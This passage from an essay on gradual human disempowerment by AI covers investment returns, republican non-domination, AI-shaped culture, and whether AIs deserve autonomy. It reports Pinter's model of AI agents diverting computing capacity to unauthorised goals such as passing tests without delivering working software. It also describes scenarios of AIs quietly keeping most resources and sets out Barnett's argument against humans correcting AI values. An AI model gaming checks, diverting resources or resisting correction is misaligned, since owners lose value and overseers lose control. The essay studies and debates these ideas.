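| 0 | – | 90% |
| 100 | about 2,200-fold | 59% |
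| 200 | about 4.8 million-fold | 19% |
| 300 | about 11 billion-fold | 3.5% |

These growth rates are not a forecast over such periods, but they show how little people might notice a loss of buying power. After a century, people are 2,200 times richer and still own most of the world's wealth. Total wealth, however, has grown about 3,400-fold, so if land prices have kept pace with it, people can afford about a third less land than at the start.

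The same gap would open if both groups earned 10% but people spent two percentage points of it on living expenses while the AIs reinvested everything. Retirees live on their returns, so a population of retirees would tend to become poorer relative to anyone who saved more.

### Whether AI advisers would protect human investors

One commenter thought that Millidge's comparison would fail if AIs were reliably aligned with their owners. For the two cases to match, aristocrats who held a given percentage of the capital in 1800 would have needed the same percentage of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. With that help, the commenter argued, they would have had no trouble moving their wealth into factories.

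Tom Davidson makes much the same case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. People don't need to understand the new economy to invest in it, because a superhuman AI can invest for them. Competition doesn't require AIs to own the capital either, since a human owner can compete just as hard by letting an AI make money unsupervised. Even if AIs did earn wages, people could build more AIs so quickly that their wages might fall to the cost of running them.

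Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among the few people who own most of the capital, not to pass to AIs. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson also tried to make the best case against this view. In it, companies gain an edge by using AIs that are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. People come to accept AIs spending some resources on their own aims. Good advice is available, but most people prefer AIs that play down the long-term cost. Sensible investors keep their money in the stock market but become a shrinking minority.

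Good advisers could help people earn the same returns on their investments as AIs, but could not make people save as much. Davidson's conclusion therefore depends heavily on AIs owning little for themselves. If AIs could own wealth and reinvest all of it, honest advice would not stop people's share of wealth from falling unless people also lived very frugally.

The advisers might also work partly for themselves. Pinter (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models this possibility in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In the model, firms produce goods with human labour and AI services. Each owner gives computing capacity to an AI agent, which divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without delivering the intended software. The agent values both the firm's profit and its score on the unauthorised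 task, but the score is worth nothing to the owner. The owner knows this but cannot control how the agent uses the capacity. The agent diverts capacity until the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit would matter as much to it as the score gained.

In this model, falling wages discourage the agents from diverting capacity. Diversion leaves less AI capacity for useful work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives each agent a reason to do more of it. But diversion also raises the risk of a common loss that destroys part of the economy's output. Such a loss would cut profits but not the agents' scores, so the risk makes useful work less attractive. The economy can therefore settle at either a low level of diversion or a high, self-sustaining one.

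To estimate the size of the problem, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied a single outcome with fairly low diversion "for now", but their pessimistic ones allowed much larger losses. These estimates are weak evidence, and Pinter presents them as exploratory. The bigger difficulty for retirees is that this restraint works through wages, which would hardly matter after full automation. A version of the model with two industries adds a second restraint, through the prices of goods, which might still work after full automation.

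Pinter's agents earn a score rather than savings, so they never become rich themselves, but they could still make their owners poorer. If an agent diverted a fifth of a 10% return, its owner would keep 8%, which is the human return in the table above.

### Who could afford to retire

Even if Davidson is right that the wealth would stay with humans, most people would still need to own some of it. Trammell and Patel report that about 25% of Americans have no net wealth and that 42% own no stocks. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house one of the worst assets to hold in an automated economy, because it doesn't help produce computers, robots or energy.

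They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. They suggest it might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, because stocks are much more concentrated than other wealth. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

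They expect the gap to keep widening after that, because the rich save more and can buy investments that are closed to others. In the United States, privately held firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. An AI adviser is little help to small investors if they can't buy the best shares.

Duvenaud and the essay by Trammell and Patel both gave AI companies as examples of this. Duvenaud said in August 2025 that ordinary people could not invest directly in Anthropic or xAI, and Trammell and Patel made the same point about xAI and American retirement accounts. That is no longer true. SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Up to 20% of the shares on offer were for individual investors (Revell, *Anthropic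 begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), and many Americans could soon own some through index funds and workplace pension plans (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). In June, OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

However, the public could buy only after much of the growth had happened. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reported that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, compared with an offer price of $83. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reported that the two venture capital firms each held a stake worth about $25 billion after the offering. Someone who bought when trading opened at $111.50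 had lost 13% by the end of the day. This fits Millidge's view that outsiders miss the early growth of a new industry.

But the listings also count against Trammell and Patel's prediction that companies will have less reason to go public as wealth becomes concentrated, because small investors will have so little money to invest. So far, building AI has been so expensive that developers want the public's money.

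To help people who own nothing, Trammell and Patel recommend a steep, progressive tax on capital. It would need international agreement, because investors could quickly put their new robot factories in another country. Investors can't move land abroad, but Trammell and Patel think a tax on natural resources could do little to limit inequality while resources earn only 5% of income.

Such a tax could do more for basic security. In the 1,000-fold example, 5% of income would be 5,000 units, two and a half times what people receive from all sources. If a government shared out this money, the payments would rise and fall with rents, so even people without land would have some protection if AI systems bid up the price of land, for as long as the government kept paying them.

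## Whether influence matters when welfare is secure

If nobody ever takes people's income and it never loses its buying power, the retirement objection rests on premise 5, the claim that influence matters only as a means to welfare.

Imagine two futures in which the same number of people live equally healthy, comfortable and happy lives for ever. In the first, they run their own affairs. In the second, they depend on a power that could end their comfort but never does, and they trust it enough not to worry. If premise 5 is true, people have no reason to prefer the self-governing future for its own sake.

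Many people would still prefer to keep their influence, but perhaps only because they don't fully believe that the comfort would last. Nobody has ever known a ruler who deserved trust forever, so it is hard to imagine the dependent future without imagining some risk. To reject premise 5, someone has to name something this future lacks even if the comfort does last.

### The kindly master

Philip Pettit would say that people whose welfare is secure but who have no influence lack freedom. He is a leading defender of republicanism, the philosophical view that freedom means non-domination. A party dominates you if it could interfere with you at will, whether or not it ever does. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton 2025) quotes Pettit's fuller definition, in which the stronger party can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other person is in a position to make.

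The standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. Pettit thinks this slave is unfree, however unlikely the master is to interfere, because he acts only with the master's permission. He would be free if freedom only meant that nobody gets in your way, but he has reason to flatter the master and could do nothing if the master changed his mind. Pettit compares this to walking through open doors past a doorkeeper who can shut any of them.

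Someone can also interfere with you without dominating you. If you give a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make them promise to return it only at a day's notice, they restrict you by refusing to hand it over tonight, but on your own terms. Similarly, people could let AI run almost everything without becoming unfree, as long as they set the terms and could change them, which they can't do in the dependent future.

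Lovett and Pettit write in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that republicans usually object to domination for reasons connected with the dominated person's well-being, though some followers of Kant object on other grounds. If a life under a master goes worse even when it feels the same, the two futures are equal in comfort but not in welfare. Someone could then prefer self-government and still accept premise 5.

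Other philosophers deny that the kindly master takes away any freedom. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes critics who think the value of non-domination depends only on how likely interference is over time. One of them, Matthew Kramer, imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but prefers to forage and meditate alone. Kramer thinks the giant dominates them without making them less free. The chance of interference in the dependent future is zero, so on this view its people are free.

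Simpson has some sympathy with the philosopher Niko Kolodny's view that the real wrong of slavery is the slave's inferior status. People who depended on AI might well have inferior status too. But according to Lovett and Pettit, Kolodny thinks a firm disposition not to use one's power is enough to prevent subordination. An AI might have such a disposition.

*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, even if AI always acts in humanity's best interests. It compares that situation to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them well. People could either submit or insist on deciding for themselves and get worse results.

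Few people would need to go that far to prefer the self-governing future. Comfort is equal in both futures, so valuing autonomy even slightly is enough. The preference is therefore weak evidence of how much comfort anyone should give up for influence. Someone who would give up 1% of their comfort for self-government, but no more, rejects premise 5 and could still find retirement a good deal.

### Being at everyone else's mercy

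Barnett observes that every individual is already helpless against the rest of society combined, which is also a problem for Pettit. If people are unfree whenever others could overpower them, then nobody has ever been free, and people in the self-governing future would be unfree too.

Simpson develops a similar objection with a slave who has three masters. None is strong enough to interfere with him alone, but any two could together. All three are kind, so none tries. Simpson argues that this slave depends on his masters' goodwill just as much as a slave with one kindly master does. But everyone who lives among other people is in that position, including presidents and generals, because some group could always gang up on them. Any protection would have to come from other people, who could gang up on them too.

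Simpson gives the example of a Dalit, a member of the group at the bottom of India's caste system, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. In the past, villagers might have lynched him for it. Now suppose they have all sincerely rejected caste, and he uses the well without fear. Only the villagers' beliefs have changed, and on Pettit's account such goodwill does not make anyone free. Simpson concludes that the account is wrong and that freedom always depends partly on other people's decency. If so, people in the dependent future could be free under a decent AI.

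Lovett and Pettit reply that a group needs more than strength to dominate someone. Its members must also be able to act together if they wanted to, which means they would know of each other's wish and have a plan they could all follow. In their example, a woman jogs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her, but two strangers who both wanted to would not know this about each other, and asking around would be risky. They contrast this with a Black customer entering a café full of white people in the American South in the early twentieth century. Everyone there knew that if one person told the Black customer to leave, the others would help. The white customers therefore dominated the Black customer even if they said nothing.

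This answer seems right about joggers, and it weakens Barnett's comparison. Billions of people can't easily agree to rob one person, but AI systems might be copies of the same model and exchange messages constantly, which would make them more like the people in the café. Lovett and Pettit's reply doesn't apply to the dependent future, because the power there can act at any time.

It is less clear how much protection is enough. Lovett and Pettit propose an "eyeball test", under which people should be able to look each other in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Moen, in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023), accepts that republican freedom might be possible but finds its protection requirement too vague to say for certain.

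### Whether retired people would share control

States can also overpower any citizen, but republicans do not want to abolish them. They think state power is tolerable if the people subject to it share control of it. Citizens can vote, protest and go to court, and they can resist together if the government attacks democracy itself. So a republican would accept the dependent future if its people shared similar control of the AI.

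People might have a formal right to override superintelligent AI, but *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies Pettit's test and concludes that such a right is worth little without the practical ability to use it. By contrast, most legislators could not make a central bank's decisions as well as the bank does, but they understand enough to change its mandate, and occasionally do. The usual remedies for an institution that dominates people are to replace its officials or narrow its powers, but these would not help much if people were under AI's power because it was so much more capable than they were.

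Comfort could also weaken people's control. Lovett and Pettit admit that citizens may be unable to resist a government if they are "bought off, in an old image, by bread and circuses". Retired humanity would have plenty of food and entertainment. A protester in a country bought off this way cannot count on anyone else to join in.

Davidson, who cares mainly about whether decisions turn out well, sees less to regret in handing them over. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares letting them make big decisions to letting a ten-year-old do so. Well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control by getting them more of what they want. A republican like Pettit, who cares about whose permission people need, can accept much of this, because people do not need to make each decision as long as they can take the power back.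 But parents do not let a ten-year-old take back power over big decisions, so if Davidson's comparison is apt, people would be better off without that option.

### Lost potential

Even a power that could never harm people might leave them unable to achieve much. Philosophers distinguish "power over" someone from "power to" do something. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales applies this distinction to the question of what disempowerment means. Pettit's objection concerns power over people, while Kulveit and colleagues also worry about people's power to do things.

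Kulveit and colleagues draw on the philosopher Toby Ord, who counts a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. In the earlier example, people end up with 2,000 of the economy's 100,000 units. Proponents of the retirement objection compare that with the 100 units people started with, while Kulveit and colleagues compare it with the whole 100,000. Humanity could have put all 100,000 towards goals it chose, but AI systems spend 98,000 of them on calculations that people may neither understand nor care about.

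The size of the loss depends on what would have happened otherwise. If people could keep control only by slowing AI down, so that the economy grew 10-fold instead of 1,000-fold, they would direct 1,000 units, half as much as in retirement. They would need more than 20-fold growth to come out ahead. However, a slower economy could eventually grow past that point, whereas people in retirement would have permanently lost control of the other 98% of the economy.

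Comfortable people might not mind disempowerment enough to prevent it. Davidson sketches a scenario in which AIs give people a little of what they want and divert more than 99% of resources to their own ends. The people in charge would lose the chance to use the universe for anything that humans value, but they wouldn't die, so they have no strong selfish reason to stop the AIs.

The argument from potential assumes that something matters besides the comfort of the people who will exist anyway. The spare resources could go toward discoveries or great works of art, or they could support many more happy lives. Someone who cares only about welfare could therefore accept a version of the argument that counts those extra lives. That version doesn't apply to the two futures, because they contain the same number of people. So someone who values discovery and art only for the enjoyment they give would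 see no loss in the dependent future.

### A rich society that never changes

A related worry is that people would have nothing left to strive for. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes a No Set Gauge essay that imagines a future like a much richer but more unequal Norway. AI does all the work, including starting companies. Everyone has equally good investment advice and earns the same return, so the rich stay rich and nobody else catches up. AIs are also better poets and philosophers than humans, so people care about someone's writing only if they know the writer personally. People compete for status among their friends, and some families are important because an uncle once worked at OpenAI.

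Astral Codex Ten gives reasons to doubt that society would stay frozen in this way. Governments might tax large fortunes until they shrank, which the blog describes as pretty likely, or rich people might have so many children that each inherited little. People might also settle other star systems or live in virtual worlds of their own design.

Most of these possibilities would make people more equal without giving them more influence. A wealth tax could give everyone the same income and still leave them unable to change anything outside their own circle. People would exercise some influence by voting for the tax, though, and settlers who founded a new society would have more.

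Self-government would not fully solve the problem either, because people who controlled their AIs would still write worse poems than the AIs did. Most people already have almost no effect on the wider world, since each has one vote among millions. So the dependent future would mainly take away what people can do together, such as ending a war or changing the law. Anyone who counts that as a loss has to think that taking part in something important makes a life better even when it does not make it more pleasant.

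### Whether contentment can be trusted

The thought experiment also assumes that someone could tell whether people were equally well off in the two futures, but asking them might not work. Krook recalls that defenders of slavery in the American South insisted that slaves were happy, and that Northerners often remarked on how happy slaves looked singing in the fields. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy.

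Those observers misread people who knew they were miserable. AI could create a harder problem by changing what people want, so that they sincerely report being content. Kulveit and colleagues point out that culture shapes preferences as well as reflecting them, and that many past cultures would have found the modern Western emphasis on individual freedom wrong or incomprehensible. The preference for self-government may likewise be a product of the culture people grew up in.

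Their example is Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is flourishing while their cultures remain marginal. Many Indigenous people object to their marginal position, which an observer who measured only artistic output might overlook. They can object partly because they have their own traditions to judge that position by. If AI produced nearly all culture, people might have no such independent standard.

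Davidson doubted that culture would become harmful to people who still had money. AI might supply most culture, but humans would decide what to consume. People who fell for harmful content would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

Kulveit replied that economists usually take preferences as given, whereas culture largely sets them, so "culture is what the consumers are made of". His example was anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan by people with very little money, that influence right-wing discussion on American Twitter. He thought they affected Elon Musk's views, even though Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson answered that ideas that were bad for Musk had generally reduced his influence, and that humans would own the AIs that make culture. A commenter responded that humans already own the companies that make clickbait.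 Another commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that even if pro-human groups paid for only 1% of content, that content might be as engaging as the rest, and people might like it more.

Davidson's filter probably works against ideas that make people visibly fail, but it would work much less well against ideas that make people pleasant, healthy and uninterested in running anything, because their lives would look successful.

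Not every change of mind under AI influence is suspect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with AI, does not count deference alone as disempowerment. The test is whether it leads people to a distorted picture of reality or to value judgments that are not authentically theirs. Someone whose AI adviser persuades them with true facts and good reasons has lost nothing. After a few generations of AI-made culture, though, it might be hard to tell which values were authentic.

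Whether people with engineered tastes are well off depends on what welfare is. If it is pleasant experience, they are. If it is getting what you want, changing people's wants to fit what they have would count as helping them, which many philosophers consider a flaw in that theory. If a good life also requires things like knowledge or real achievement, people could be content and still be missing something important. Only on the last view would universal contentment be weak evidence that the retirement had gone well.

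### An impartial case for stepping aside

The comparison so far has counted only humans. Barnett argues that this is a mistake because AIs may be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. If they are, a flourishing AI civilisation could make the future in which humans are dependent the better one.

*The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* starts from the principle that it should not matter whether a mind runs on neurons or chips. Parents let children grow up, become powerful and pursue their own goals, and Barnett sees no moral reason to refuse the same to a sufficiently sophisticated AI. Barnett leans towards preference utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is whichever best satisfies the preferences of everyone who has them. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett calls putting human values ahead of AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless" from an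 impartial point of view.

Barnett also asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people whose parents designed them to serve. If one of them wanted to do something else, even something harmless like collecting paperclips, the parents would call this "misalignment" and rewrite the child's mind. Most people would be horrified, and Barnett thinks they should feel the same about much of what researchers propose to do to advanced AIs. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, Barnett adds that few people regret the aristocracy's loss of power, because industrialisation made so many others better off.

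*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reduces the disagreement to one number, λ, which is 0 if resources that AIs use for themselves are pure waste and 1 if they count fully as a successor's welfare. Applied to the earlier example, and treating spending as a rough measure of welfare, this gives

*value of the outcome = 2,000 + 98,000 × λ*

The total is 2,000 if AIs don't count and 100,000 if they count fully. With λ at only about 0.02, the AIs' share would add as much to the total as everything people receive. Even a small chance that AIs matter could therefore outweigh all human comfort in the calculation.

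Nobody knows what λ should be. Barnett expects advanced AIs to have rich inner lives, because consciousness seems to be common among animals and probably does something useful for them. A commenter, Guillaume Corlouer, objected that an AI might plan and reason well without experiencing anything, and that preferences may not matter in a being that feels nothing. Under Barnett's preference utilitarianism, an AI's preferences can matter even if it doesn't feel pleasure or pain as people do, so he and Corlouer disagree about ethics as well as about whether AIs will be conscious. Another commenter pointed out that AIs' preferences depend heavily on how people train them, and that an AI trained to be obliging might sign away its rights if its developer asked. If engineered contentment is poor evidence that humans are doing well, the same is true for AIs.

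A blunter reply is that people who decide to value the welfare of whoever controls the future will, by definition, approve of any takeover. In the comments on Millidge's essay about capital, one reader asked whether another commenter's version of the argument amounted to surrendering in advance, and if so, whether they could have all of that commenter's belongings. The other commenter had predicted that the view would become more popular. The critic agreed but, because winners are usually glad they won, expected that most of those who held it would not be human.

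This criticism is not quite fair to Barnett, whose argument excludes violence and theft and would give no weight to a winner without preferences. But it does weaken the comparison with the aristocracy, because the people who feel no regret today are mostly descendants of those who gained, and nobody now doubts that factory workers could feel pain.

Duvenaud thinks people can avoid choosing between human and AI welfare for now. In the interview with Wiblin, he said people should keep control and could create an AI civilisation later if they decided it would be wonderful. If they lose control, he expects competition to shape the future and to favour "locust-like beings" that want growth for its own sake. He thought it would be a strange coincidence if losing power by accident led to a future people would have chosen.

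Wiblin objected that some things might be good whether or not any human approves of them, so machines could create a valuable future that nobody had endorsed. Duvenaud takes morality seriously, but he does not believe in that kind of value because he thinks moral facts depend on what is in people's heads. His advice to keep people in charge does not depend entirely on this view. Someone who believes in objective value could also accept it, if people are more likely to discover what is valuable than whatever wins a competition.

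Like premise 5, Duvenaud's argument treats influence as a means, but to a good future for everyone who matters and not only to human comfort. It also assumes that people would choose well. Barnett could answer that slaveholders were poor judges of when to free their slaves. Waiting seems wise as long as it does little harm, because people can hand over control later but cannot undo a permanent loss of it. However, the delay would harm any AIs that already have moral claims.
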